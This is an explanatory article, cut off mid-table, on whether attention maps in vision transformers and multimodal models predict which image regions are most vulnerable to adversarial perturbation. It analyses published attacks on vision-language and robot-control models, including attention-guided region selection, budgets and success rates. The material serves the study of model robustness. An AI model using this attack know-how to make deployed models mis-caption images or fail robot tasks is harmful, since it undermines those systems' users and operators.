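# Do attention scores in vision transformers and multimodal models predict which image regions are most sensitive to adversarial perturbation?

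## Attention scores, loss sensitivity and how the two are compared

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small squares, processes them as a sequence, and exchanges information between them. Attention scores, which are numbers between 0 and 1, determine how heavily one part of the image draws on another. Multimodal models, language models that also take images as input, use the same mechanism to connect the words they generate to parts of an image. The scores can be laid over the image as a heatmap, and people commonly interpret its bright areas as the places where the model is looking.

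Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an image, chosen to push a model toward an error. The same amount of change can affect the model greatly in one region and hardly at all in another. If regions with high attention scores were also the most sensitive, attention maps would be a useful way to find those regions, because the maps take little compute and someone who cannot see inside a model could use a map from an open one. Testing this requires specifying both the map and the measure of sensitivity, since a model produces thousands of possible attention maps for a single image, and researchers measure sensitivity in at least four ways that need not agree.

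### From patches to attention scores

The standard vision transformer design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 therefore has 196 patches. Each colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get a vector, the patch's token, and adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token doesn't represent a patch. It gathers information from the other tokens, and the classifier uses only its final state.

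The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a small network that processes every token separately. The model adds both outputs, each as it is produced, to the token's existing values through what is called a residual connection.

In the attention step, learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query $q_i$ of token $i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ by a dot product, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and applies the softmax:

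$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The attention score is $a_{ij}$. If a token's scaled dot products with three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, its attention scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token then receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.

The attention scores in a row sum to 1, so one token's score can rise only if others fall. Each score is a weight on a token's value vector, so even a high score contributes almost nothing to the output when that vector is close to zero. This is one reason to be careful when interpreting the attention sinks that *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes in multimodal models.

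Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, in separate heads with their own matrices. A small vision transformer with 12 layers and 6 heads per layer produces 72 grids of 197 by 197 scores, or about 2.8 million numbers for one image. Correlating them with loss sensitivity patch by patch requires first reducing them to one number per patch.

### Making one map

The most common shortcut keeps only the class token's row. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) took that row from the last layer of a model with 8 by 8 pixel patches and arranged its patch scores in a grid over the image, one grid per head. They had trained their models without labels, and the grids traced the outlines of objects more clearly than those from supervised models. The usual way to get a single map, described in *Image Segmentation in Foundation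 Model Era* (2024), is to average over the heads. Averaging hides differences between heads. With six heads, a patch gets the same average whether one head gives it 0.6 and the other five give it 0, or all six give it 0.1.

An attention map can also start from the patch tokens instead of the class token. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compares the class token's map with the average of the patch tokens' maps. Both outlined salient objects about equally well in most models, but for CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, the patch-token average was far better in the final layer. The comparison measured overlap with objects, so it doesn't show which map would better track sensitivity.

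There is a deeper problem with late layers. By the twelfth layer, the token at a given position has absorbed content from all over the image, so a high score on it no longer points to one patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the scores back to the input. The method averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix $W$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers:

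$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1, \qquad A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I$$

Each entry of $R$ sums the products of the mixed weights along every route from an input token to a final token. For example, if the layer 2 weight from the class token to some token is 0.4, and the layer 1 weight from that token to a patch is 0.5, the route adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the patch's total.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. In a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, they blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, raw last-layer attention scored 0.29 against these changes, and rollout, which is computed from the same model's attention scores, scored 0.71. Rollout agreed less well with input gradients, scoring 0.54 on the verb model and only 0.13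 on a larger pretrained model that classified sentiment.

Rollout also leaves out the values, the output projections, the normalisation and the small per-token networks, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. They do not treat it as a faithful account of what drives a prediction. They also show that multiplying matrices whose rows sum to 1 can make the rows more and more alike, an effect that grew with depth in the models they trained on medical tables. Once the rows are nearly equal, the class token's map is nearly the same as any other token's, and they point out that this uniformity alone is not evidence that the model has learned anything. They did not test vision transformers, but rollout uses the same multiplication there.

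In the multimodal models that *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) studies, a vision transformer processes the image patches, and a connector converts its output into image tokens for the language model. These tokens go before the question's tokens, and the language model then generates its answer one token at a time. At every layer, each text token has a query and each image token has a key, so the text token's row of attention scores includes a block for the image tokens, called cross-modal attention. *Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs* (2026) shows how to extract this block and reshape it into a grid.

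The methods differ from this point. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, have the model caption the image, average the heads of one chosen layer, rescale each word's scores to sum to 1 over the image, and average over the caption's content words. They define regional attention as the mean of this map over the patches in a region. The rescaling discards how much of each word's attention went to the image rather than the surrounding text. Zhang and colleagues use only the token that starts the answer. Where the connector blends patches, they multiply by the connector's attention to map the scores back to image positions. They then divide by the map that the model produces for a generic request to describe the image, so that positions that score high under any prompt cancel out. Two studies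 can therefore both report cross-modal attention for the same image and model but use rather different maps.

### The budget and the first-order formula

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the explanation of adversarial perturbations that most later work builds on. Call the image $x$ and the perturbation $\delta$. An L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ requires $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel value $i$, which limits how much each value can change but not how many can change. Kwak and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 16/255$, so each colour value can shift by at most 16 of its 255 steps.

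An adversarial patch, a small area whose pixels the attacker may set freely, looks like a different kind of attack. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, point out that it fits the same description. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so complete freedom is the same as a budget of 0.5 around mid-grey. (Here "patch" means the altered area, which need not line up with the squares that the transformer cuts.)

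Now suppose an attacker may change only the pixels in a region $R$. Let $L$ be the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and let $g_i$ be its gradient at pixel value $i$, meaning the rate at which $L$ changes as that value changes. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_{i \in R} g_i \delta_i .$$

The budget applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The largest possible value of $g_i\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon|g_i|$, and the attacker reaches it by moving the full distance in the direction of the gradient's sign, $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Adding up gives the first-order sensitivity of the region:

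$$\Delta L_R \approx \varepsilon \sum_{i \in R} |g_i| .$$

If three pixel values have gradients 0.5, −2 and 1, and each can change by at most 0.01, an attacker can raise the loss by about 0.01 × (0.5 + 2 + 1) = 0.035. The calculation uses the absolute values of the gradients because their plain sum, −0.5, doesn't measure how much an attacker could raise the loss.

Adversarial changes affect the loss much more than random noise does because their effects add up instead of mostly cancelling. A 16 by 16 colour patch has 768 values. If all its gradients have the same size, changes that match the gradients' signs add up to 768 units, while changes with random signs typically leave about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28.

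The approximation is most reliable for small perturbations. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) gives the error as of order $\varepsilon^2$, so halving a small budget halves the effect but cuts the error to roughly a quarter. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) also derive the formula for other kinds of budget, and they acknowledge that higher-order terms can dominate once a perturbation has a finite size. The first-order term accounted for most of the effect in their own experiments, but those experiments used barely visible changes. There is little reason to expect the formula to hold for an adversarial patch, with its budget of 0.5.

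The formula is a sum, so larger regions score higher simply because they are larger, whereas regional attention is a mean. A fair comparison needs regions of equal size or a sensitivity score divided by area. Attention scores do not appear in the formula, so they can affect sensitivity only through the gradient, which passes back through every attention layer to reach the pixels.

### Four measures that go by one name

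Gradient saliency is the sensitivity measure that requires the least computation, since it takes a single backward pass through the model. If the gradient is taken from the loss and its absolute values are summed over a region, the result is the quantity in the formula above. Studies often compute a variant, such as the gradient of one class's score or the square root of the summed squares. These variants can rank regions differently even on the same unperturbed image.

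A more direct approach is to take one small step in the region and measure how much the loss changes. The result matches the formula for a tiny step along the sign of the gradient, but a larger step also captures some of the loss's curvature. Kwak and colleagues measure sensitivity this way when they compare it with regional attention.

Real attacks take many steps, usually by projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes as repeating the single sign step. Each step moves the pixels a little and returns any that exceed the budget to their limit, and the gradient is then recomputed. In the main experiments of Kwak and colleagues, each step moves a pixel value by 1/255 and the attack runs for 300 steps. A value that kept moving in one direction would reach its limit after 16 steps. Much of the optimisation therefore happens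 some distance from the original image, where the gradients and attention scores may no longer resemble those at the start.

Studies usually report the outcome of such an attack as the attack success rate or as robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. Both depend on whether the attack crosses the threshold at which the model's answer becomes wrong. An attack on one region may raise the loss a lot without changing the answer, while an attack on another region may raise it only modestly but change the answer for an image that the model was already close to getting wrong.

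Unlike all of these, the removal test involves blanking or blurring a region and measuring how the output changes. The change to the region is large and isn't optimised to do harm. A linear model shows how far the result can differ from adversarial sensitivity. Let the score be $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Setting a region to black lowers the score by $\sum_{i\in R} w_i x_i$, while an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can move it by $\varepsilon\sum_{i\in R}|w_i|$. Suppose the region has two pixel values, both at 0.5, with weights 3 and −3. Blanking them leaves the score unchanged, but an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can shift it by 0.18. Blanking a region that is already black also gives zero, whatever the weights are.

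The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) deleted pixels from images of semiconductor wafers in the order a heatmap ranked them, and tracked how the model's score changed. A lower area under that curve means the pixels ranked highest mattered more to the score. With black as the fill, the area was 0.211 for attention rollout on a vision transformer, against 0.432 to 0.525 for three other networks with a gradient-based heatmap. With blur instead, the order of the networks reversed.

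This kind of disagreement is normal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods for scoring input features, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If established measures of importance agree this weakly with each other, attention cannot agree closely with all of them.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

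Most studies use a single correlation coefficient to measure how well attention matches sensitivity, and the choice of coefficient can change the conclusion. The following example uses five equally large regions of an image, with invented numbers in arbitrary units. Rank 1 is the lowest.

| Region | Regional attention | Loss change | Attention rank | Loss rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
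| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Let $u_i$ be the amount by which the attention of region $i$ exceeds the average of its column, and $v_i$ the same for its loss change; either can be negative. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i u_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)}} .$$

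Both columns have a mean of 6. The numerator is 241 and the denominator is 250, so $r = 0.96$. This near-perfect correlation depends on region E, which contributes 196 of the 241. The coefficient for the other four regions alone is −0.8.

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to the ranks, so the size of region E's lead doesn't affect it. The rank differences are 3, 0, 0, 3 and 0, their squares sum to 18, and the coefficient is $1 - 6\cdot18/(5\cdot24) = 0.1$. Kendall's coefficient compares the regions in pairs. A pair agrees if the region with more attention also has the larger loss change. The four pairs that include E agree, as does the pair of B and C, and the other five disagree. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives $(5-5)/10 = 0$.

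Attention maps are prone to this pattern because they tend to have a few very bright spots. In the images of Kwak and colleagues, the brightest tenth of the map had about six times the mean attention of the dimmest four fifths. An attacker who can perturb only one region could use the map to correctly choose the outlier, E, but anyone comparing the remaining regions would do better to ignore it.

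Pearson's coefficient can also understate a relationship. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical paper on the same statistical problem, has an example where one quantity always rises with the other, but along a curve, and the coefficient is only 0.78. In a simulation in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, a single distant point inflated Pearson's coefficient between two unrelated variables but barely changed Spearman's, which is based on ranks. A large group of such points inflated both. Regions from one unusual image could act as such a group, so it is safer to compute the correlation within each image and then average the results than to pool regions from many images.

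These choices make it possible to test whether regions with higher attention are more sensitive to attack. An attacker gets the same L-infinity budget in two equally large regions of one image, and the test is whether the region with the higher regional attention yields the larger change in loss. Kwak and colleagues conclude that it generally does in multimodal models. The answer could change with another layer, another model, a much larger budget, or one of the other three measures of sensitivity.

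## Does choosing regions by attention make attacks stronger?

A correlation between regional attention and loss sensitivity doesn't guarantee that attention helps an attacker. Kwak and colleagues found such a correlation when they perturbed regions with single gradient steps. They also ran full attacks that used attention to choose where to change the image, and control attacks that didn't. The difference between the results measures how useful the correlation is in practice.

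The attack, SAGA (Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack), alters an image to make a model describe it with text the attacker has chosen. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open multimodal model, supplies the attention map, and three CLIP models supply the gradients. The altered images then go to a target model whose internals the attack never uses. A separate language model rates how closely the target's caption matches the chosen text, and a rating above 0.5 counts as a success. Because the attention map comes from a different model, it can help only if the regions Qwen3-VL-8B attends to most are also sensitive in the CLIP models and the target.

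### Bright, random and dim regions

The attack runs in ten stages of 30 steps each. In the first stage it alters regions drawn from the brightest tenth of the patches, in the second from the brightest fifth, and so on until the last stage, which draws on the whole image. To test whether attention mattered, Kwak and colleagues kept this schedule and swapped the high-attention regions for random or low-attention ones. The attack success rates were:

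| Target model | High attention | Random | Low attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 47% | 45% | 43% |

On both targets, attacks on high-attention regions outperform attacks on random regions by about 2 points and attacks on low-attention regions by 3 to 4. The correlation would predict this order, but the gaps are small.

Whether gaps of this size could be chance depends on the number of images. The paper doesn't state it for this test, but its main comparison used 1,000 pairs of an image and a target text. With 1,000 images per condition and success rates near 48%, the standard error of a difference between two independent groups is

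$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.48 \times 0.52}{1000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. The advantage over random regions is then less than one standard error on each target. The advantage over low-attention regions is 1.3 standard errors on Gemini and 1.8 on Qwen.

This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because it assumes each condition used different images. If all three used the same images, only those on which two versions of the attack had different outcomes would add to the uncertainty. If outcomes differed on a tenth of the images, the standard error would fall to about 1 point, and a 2-point gap would be more convincing. The paper doesn't report how often outcomes differed. The agreement between the two targets is also weaker evidence than it seems. SAGA doesn't use the target when it alters an image, so the same altered images can serve for both targets, and any luck in making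 them would affect both results.

An earlier version of the paper reported 51.8% for high-attention regions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same 47.2% and 46.2% for the other two conditions. Revising the high-attention figure reduced its advantage over random regions from 4.6 points to 1.8, which suggests how much such a result can change.

Because the schedule widens, the test probably also understates the difference between an attack confined to a high-attention tenth of the image and one confined to a low-attention tenth. Suppose the low-attention version mirrors the default, starting with the tenth of patches that receives the least attention and adding a tenth at each stage. The two versions then share no available patches for the first five stages, begin to overlap in the sixth and share all of them in the tenth. Averaged over the stages, they share about 35% of their available patches,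 whereas a random selection of the same size would be expected to share 55% with the high-attention version. The regions that the attack picks from these patches may overlap less, but by the end both versions have had access to the whole image. The test therefore partly compares starting with high-attention regions and starting with low-attention ones.

Still, most of SAGA's improvement over M-Attack, an earlier method that alters random crops from anywhere in the image, seems to come from how SAGA's schedule spreads the changes over the image. In the paper's main result, SAGA succeeded on 49% of images against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 36% for M-Attack with the same CLIP models, budget and number of steps. SAGA with random regions reached 47.2%, so about 11 of the 13 points of improvement came without attention.

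### The layer and the model behind the map

If sensitivity explains the advantage of bright regions, a map that correlates better with sensitivity should make a stronger attack. Kwak and colleagues tested this with maps from three layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, leaving everything else unchanged. When they measured sensitivity with single gradient steps, the maps from layers 17 and 29 correlated well with it, and the map from layer 4 less well.

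| Layer that supplies the map | Success on Qwen3-VL-235B | Success on GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 29 (default) | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 17 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The drop from layer 29 to layer 4 is 5 points on both targets, about 2.3 standard errors if each used 1,000 images. This is better evidence for attention than the comparison with random regions, although it rests on only three layers. A poor map may also be worse than none. The drop from using layer 4 was larger than the drop from using random regions, perhaps because a misleading map keeps the changes in the same unhelpful places while random choices vary. However, the two experiments used different targets, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable.

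The choice of model for producing the attention map had a less clear effect. Against LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack succeeded on 69% of images with a map from LLaVA-7B, 71% with one from LLaVA-13B and 67% with one from Qwen3-VL-8B. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, it succeeded on 61% with LLaVA-7B's map and 63% with either of the others. A map from the target's own model family therefore gave no reliable advantage, and LLaVA-7B's map was not the best even against a LLaVA model of the same size. Among five commercial targets, Qwen3-VL-8B's map worked best against four and LLaVA-13B's worked best against GPT-4.1. Averaging all three models' maps did no better than using Qwen3-VL-8B's alone.

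These results could mean that the models share many sensitive regions, or that the map affects the final success rate so little that replacing it changes almost nothing. The 2-point advantage over random regions makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

### Where attention goes when a region loses it

SAGA moves on from the regions with the highest attention because the softmax makes attention scores sum to 1. When an attack lowers the attention on one region, the total attention on the rest of the image must rise. Kwak and colleagues derive how this increase should be divided among the remaining regions.

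Take one row of attention scores over the image tokens. Let $z_j$ be the scaled dot product for token $j$, and let $Z$ be the sum of all the exponentials, so that $a_j = e^{z_j}/Z$. The attack perturbs a bright region $H$. Assume that it changes the dot products only inside $H$, and mark quantities after the attack with a prime. For any token $j$ outside $H$, the numerator stays the same and only the sum changes:

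$$\frac{a'_j}{a_j} = \frac{e^{z_j}/Z'}{e^{z_j}/Z} = \frac{Z}{Z'} .$$

The ratio does not depend on $j$, so every token outside the region grows by the same factor. To find that factor, let $m$ be the total attention on $H$ before the attack and $m'$ the total afterwards. The tokens outside held $1-m$ and now hold $1-m'$. Therefore

$$\frac{a'_j}{a_j} = \frac{1-m'}{1-m} = 1 + \frac{m-m'}{1-m} .$$

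For three tokens with dot products of 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an attack lowers the first dot product to 1, the scores become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Before rounding, the second and third scores both grow by 73%. The second gains more in absolute terms because it started higher.

Under this rule, the remaining region with the most attention gains the most, and the remaining regions keep their order. An attacker following the attention would therefore not need to recompute the map after each stage, because the original map already ranks the regions that come next. The attack results are consistent with this. SAGA normally computes its map once, and a version that recomputed the map during the attack performed about the same, with average success rates of 0.47 and 0.48. But this is weak support for the rule, because using the map at all adds only a couple of points to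 the success rate, so updating it could add little more.

The paper reports mean attention for three parts of the map before and after an attack on the brightest tenth, which allows a direct check of the rule. Given how much attention the brightest tenth lost, the rule predicts that attention will rise by about 32% in both the next-brightest tenth and the remaining four fifths. It actually rose by about 43% in the next-brightest tenth and about 27% in the rest.

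The scores must sum to 1, so the average gain outside the hotspot has to be 32% whatever the attack does. The prediction therefore isn't supported by 32% falling between the two parts' gains. The rule also predicts that the two parts gain equally, and they did not. The next-brightest part's score grew by a factor of 1.43 and the dim part's by 1.27, a ratio of 1.13. In a single softmax, that would require the next-brightest part's dot products to rise by about 0.12 relative to those of the dim part.

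There are at least two possible reasons. First, the assumption may fail because the vision transformer mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so changing the pixels of one region also alters the tokens of others. Second, averaging could produce the departure, because the map combines many heads and words, each with its own softmax. If the hotspot loses attention in one head but not in another, only the patches that the first head attends to will gain, and the averaged map will show unequal gains even if the rule holds exactly in each head. In both cases the departure favours the next-brightest region, so the order of the regions stays the same.

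Across individual regions, Kwak and colleagues report a correlation of 0.409 between the predicted and actual changes in attention, so a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for about 17% of the variation in the actual changes. The p-value is very small, $2 \times 10^{-70}$, because the test included many regions. Many other rules would also produce some positive correlation, provided that brighter regions tended to gain more in absolute terms.

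The random-region control is more informative. With 1,000 pairs and five rounds of optimisation, attacks on random regions also lowered attention on the highest-attention tenth of the image. The displaced attention went mainly to the lowest-attention four fifths, whereas attacks confined to the top tenth moved it preferentially to the next tenth. This would be expected if the rule depends on keeping the changes inside the top tenth, since random-region perturbations alter dot products all over the image. A fall in the top tenth's attention is therefore not enough to predict where the attention will go.

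None of this establishes that an attack should follow the attention. The rule describes attention scores, and a region that gains attention doesn't necessarily become more sensitive. To test whether the sequence of regions mattered, Kwak and colleagues compared SAGA with a variant that attacked a single hotspot for all 300 steps. In an earlier version of the paper, average success over four targets was 49% for SAGA and 35% for the variant. This is by far the largest effect in these experiments, but the limit on how much each pixel can change could explain it alone. A pixel can reach that limit after 16 steps, so an attack on one region can use up its allowed changes early while the pixels outside that region stay unchanged. An attack that moves to new regions can change many more pixels, whether or not attention has moved there too.

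Other changes to the schedule also made the attack weaker. The average success rate over the same four targets fell from 48% to 42% with one region per stage instead of three, to 43% with five stages, and to 46% with thirty. Several of these drops were larger than the drop from replacing bright regions with random ones on either target in that test.

### Whether sensitive regions carry over between models

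An attacker who cannot see inside the target model has to rely on another model's map, so it matters whether different models depend on the same parts of an image. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, found that different models' importance maps often disagree. They compared maps from LLaVA with maps from two CLIP vision encoders, measuring what share of the patches in either map's top fifth were in both, and computing Spearman's rank correlation over all the patches.

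| Maps compared | Overlap of the top fifths | Spearman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA and CLIP-L | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-B | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and Grad-ECLIP | 0.223 | 0.325 |

Two random selections of a fifth of the patches would have an overlap of about 0.11, since on average they share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%. LLaVA's map therefore agreed with the maps from the CLIP encoders no better than chance, even though LLaVA's own vision encoder is a CLIP-L model. A vision encoder on its own can highlight quite different regions from the ones the language model uses when it writes a caption.

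Grad-ECLIP, in the last row, produces a map for a particular text by combining each image patch's attention in a CLIP model with the gradient of the match between the image and a caption. An overlap of 0.223 means that about 36% of the patches in one map's top fifth are also in the other's, against 20% by chance. The agreement is modest, and the scores varied a good deal between images, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for Spearman's coefficient. But text-conditioned maps seem to carry over better. The same held for SigLIP, another vision encoder, whose coefficient was 0.206 with Grad-ECLIP, 0.157 with CLIP-L and −0.067 with CLIP-B.

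This may help explain why Kwak and colleagues could swap one multimodal model's map for another's with little loss. All their maps came from models that were writing a caption, so those maps were also tied to a text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues did not measure the loss change region by region in each model, so agreement between the importance maps does not establish that the models are sensitive in the same regions. They did find that hiding the patches Grad-ECLIP ranked highest removed more of the original keywords from the model's captions than hiding the same share of random patches. Those patches are therefore important for the caption, but not necessarily sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

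They also examined where VT-Attack, an existing attack on vision encoders, had the most effect. How much it changed a patch's features was almost unrelated to the patch's Grad-ECLIP rank (coefficient 0.052), and it reached only 41% of the patches in the top fifth of that ranking. Their own attack concentrates the changes on these top-ranked patches. Its success rate was 55.4% on LLaVA, compared with 46.0% for VT-Attack, and 41.2% on InternVL3, a model with a different design, compared with 31.6%.

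These gains of 9 or 10 points are much larger than the advantage of bright over random regions in SAGA, but they don't isolate the effect of choosing regions. The new attack also uses a different loss, with terms for the caption and its noun phrases. The budget isn't quite the same either. The limit averages 8/255 per pixel, but it is higher for pixels that score higher on the map. By the paper's formula, a pixel with three times the average map value may change by almost 21/255. A fair test of the map would run the same attack with the same uneven budget in randomly chosen places.

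### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models extend multimodal models to robots by turning a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Attacks on them provide another test of whether choosing regions by attention makes attacks stronger, because failure is easy to define as the robot not completing its task.

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacked OpenVLA, an open robot-control model, in simulation. The attack used an attention map from one of the model's vision encoders and changed only the 10% of patches with the highest scores. With a budget of 4/255, the robot failed 91.4% of its tasks, compared with 90.7% when the attack could change the whole image and 23.5% without an attack. At 2/255 the two versions were also almost equal, at 39.1% and 39.2%. At 8/255 both reached 100%, so that budget is too large to show any difference between them.

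Attacking the tenth of patches chosen by attention therefore worked as well as attacking all of them, but the study includes no attack on a random tenth for comparison. If any tenth would have worked nearly as well, we learn little from the result about where the model is sensitive. The only random control added unoptimised noise, which raised failures to 25.2% at 4/255. This shows only that the direction of the changes matters.

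Zhang, Tao and colleagues also report a version that alters the whole image but multiplies the gradient by the attention map. At 2/255 it raised the failure rate to 47.4%, about 8 points higher than the unweighted attack. The formulas in the paper don't explain this gain. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying by a positive attention score doesn't change the sign, so weighted and unweighted attacks should take the same steps from the same starting image. The code may do something the formulas leave out.

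*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing random control. It compares placing an adversarial patch where the instruction's cross-modal attention was highest with placing it at random, on ten simulated tasks with all other settings the same. The patch measured 42 by 42 pixels, about 3.5% of the image. Placement by attention consistently gave a higher failure rate. The paper presents the rates only as a chart and leaves comparisons with stronger ways of choosing the location to future work.

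They also tested whether to average the attention over all the frames the attacker sees at the start of the robot's movement or use only the last one. After 30 frames, using only the last frame led to failure in 81.0% of runs, against 77.7% for the average. After 10 frames, the difference was only 0.7 points. A recent map seems to help more here than in SAGA, which makes sense because the objects and the robot's arm move between frames, while SAGA's image stays the same apart from the perturbation.

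Factors other than sensitivity to adversarial changes may contribute to the advantage over random placement. One part of the attack's loss rewards shifting the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, so placing the patch where that attention is high may suit this loss. A patch there is also more likely to cover the object the robot needs to find, which would do harm even if the patch were plain grey. The comparison with random placement can't separate this effect from that of the optimised pattern.

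## Why one attention layer links attention to the gradient

In the controlled comparisons, attacks guided by attention had a small advantage, and Kwak and colleagues found a correlation between regional attention and the effect of single gradient steps. Neither result explains why attention and loss sensitivity should be related. Any link has to come through the gradient. For a model with a single attention layer, the gradient has an exact formula in which a token's attention score multiplies every term.

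### The gradient of one head

Take one head and one fixed query $q$. This is realistic for the first layer of a vision transformer, where the class token is the same for every image and so its query is too. Let $e_t$ be the vector of token $t$, $k_t = W_k e_t$ its key, $v_t = W_v e_t$ its value and $\alpha_t$ the attention score on it. The model's output is a single number $f$, the dot product of the head's output with a vector $w$:

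$$f = w \cdot \sum_s \alpha_s v_s .$$

A change in $e_t$ affects $f$ in two ways. The first, the value path, is through the value $v_t$, which enters the sum with weight $\alpha_t$. With the attention scores held constant, the gradient of $f$ with respect to $e_t$ is $\alpha_t W_v^\top w$.

The change also alters the key $k_t$, and with it the scaled dot product $z_t = q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key. Through the softmax, $z_t$ affects every attention score in the row. The score on token $t$ itself changes at the rate $\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)$, and the score on any other token $s$ at the rate $-\alpha_s\alpha_t$. Multiplying each rate by that token's contribution $w \cdot v_s$ and adding up gives

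$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_t} = \alpha_t\, w\cdot v_t - \alpha_t \sum_s \alpha_s\, w \cdot v_s = \alpha_t\,(w \cdot v_t - f).$$

The dot product itself changes with $e_t$ at the rate $W_k^\top q/\sqrt{d}$. Multiplying the two gives the attention path, and the full gradient is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\,W_v^\top w + (w\cdot v_t - f)\,\frac{W_k^\top q}{\sqrt{d}}\,\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the same for every token. If it were the only term, the gradient would be proportional to attention. The second term depends on how far the token's contribution is from $f$, the attention-weighted average of all the contributions. Giving more attention to a token whose contribution equals $f$ doesn't change $f$, because the tokens that lose attention also contribute $f$ on average.

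This carries over to pixels. The model turns every patch into a token with the same matrix, $E$, so the gradient at a patch's pixels is $E^\top$ times the gradient at its token. If the loss depends on the image only through $f$, the chain rule adds one more factor, which all patches share. Along the value path alone, an attacker with an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ can therefore change the loss by an amount proportional to

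$$\varepsilon\,\alpha_t\,\lVert E^\top W_v^\top w\rVert_1 ,$$

where the last factor is a sum of absolute values that doesn't depend on the patch. A patch with twice the attention is twice as sensitive. (This leaves out the normalisation step before the attention layer, which rescales each token separately.)

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) prove the same formula for a text classifier with one attention layer and $K$ heads (Theorem 4.1 in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*). Their version averages the expression above over the heads, each with its own matrices and attention scores. They describe the gradient as linear in attention to a first approximation, and suggest that this partly explains the correlation between attention and gradients. The attention path is not strictly linear in the attention scores because $f$ itself depends on all of them.

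*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) splits the gradient of a whole attention head into the same two parts. Its formula has an extra term for a token's effect on its own query. That term is zero here because the query belongs to the class token and only other tokens are perturbed, but it matters for the perturbed patches' own rows of attention scores.

### Three tokens in one dimension

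How closely the gradient follows attention depends on the relative size of the two paths. Suppose each token is a single number and the value factor $W_v^\top w$ is 1, so a token's contribution to the output is that number. The key factor $W_k^\top q/\sqrt{d}$ sets how strongly the number affects the dot product. Each position also adds a fixed offset to the dot product, so two tokens with the same content can receive different attention. If the attention scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the contributions are 1, 1 and −4, then $f = 0.7 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.5$.

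| Token | Attention score | Contribution | Gradient, key factor 0.05 | Gradient, key factor 1 | Change in $f$ on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
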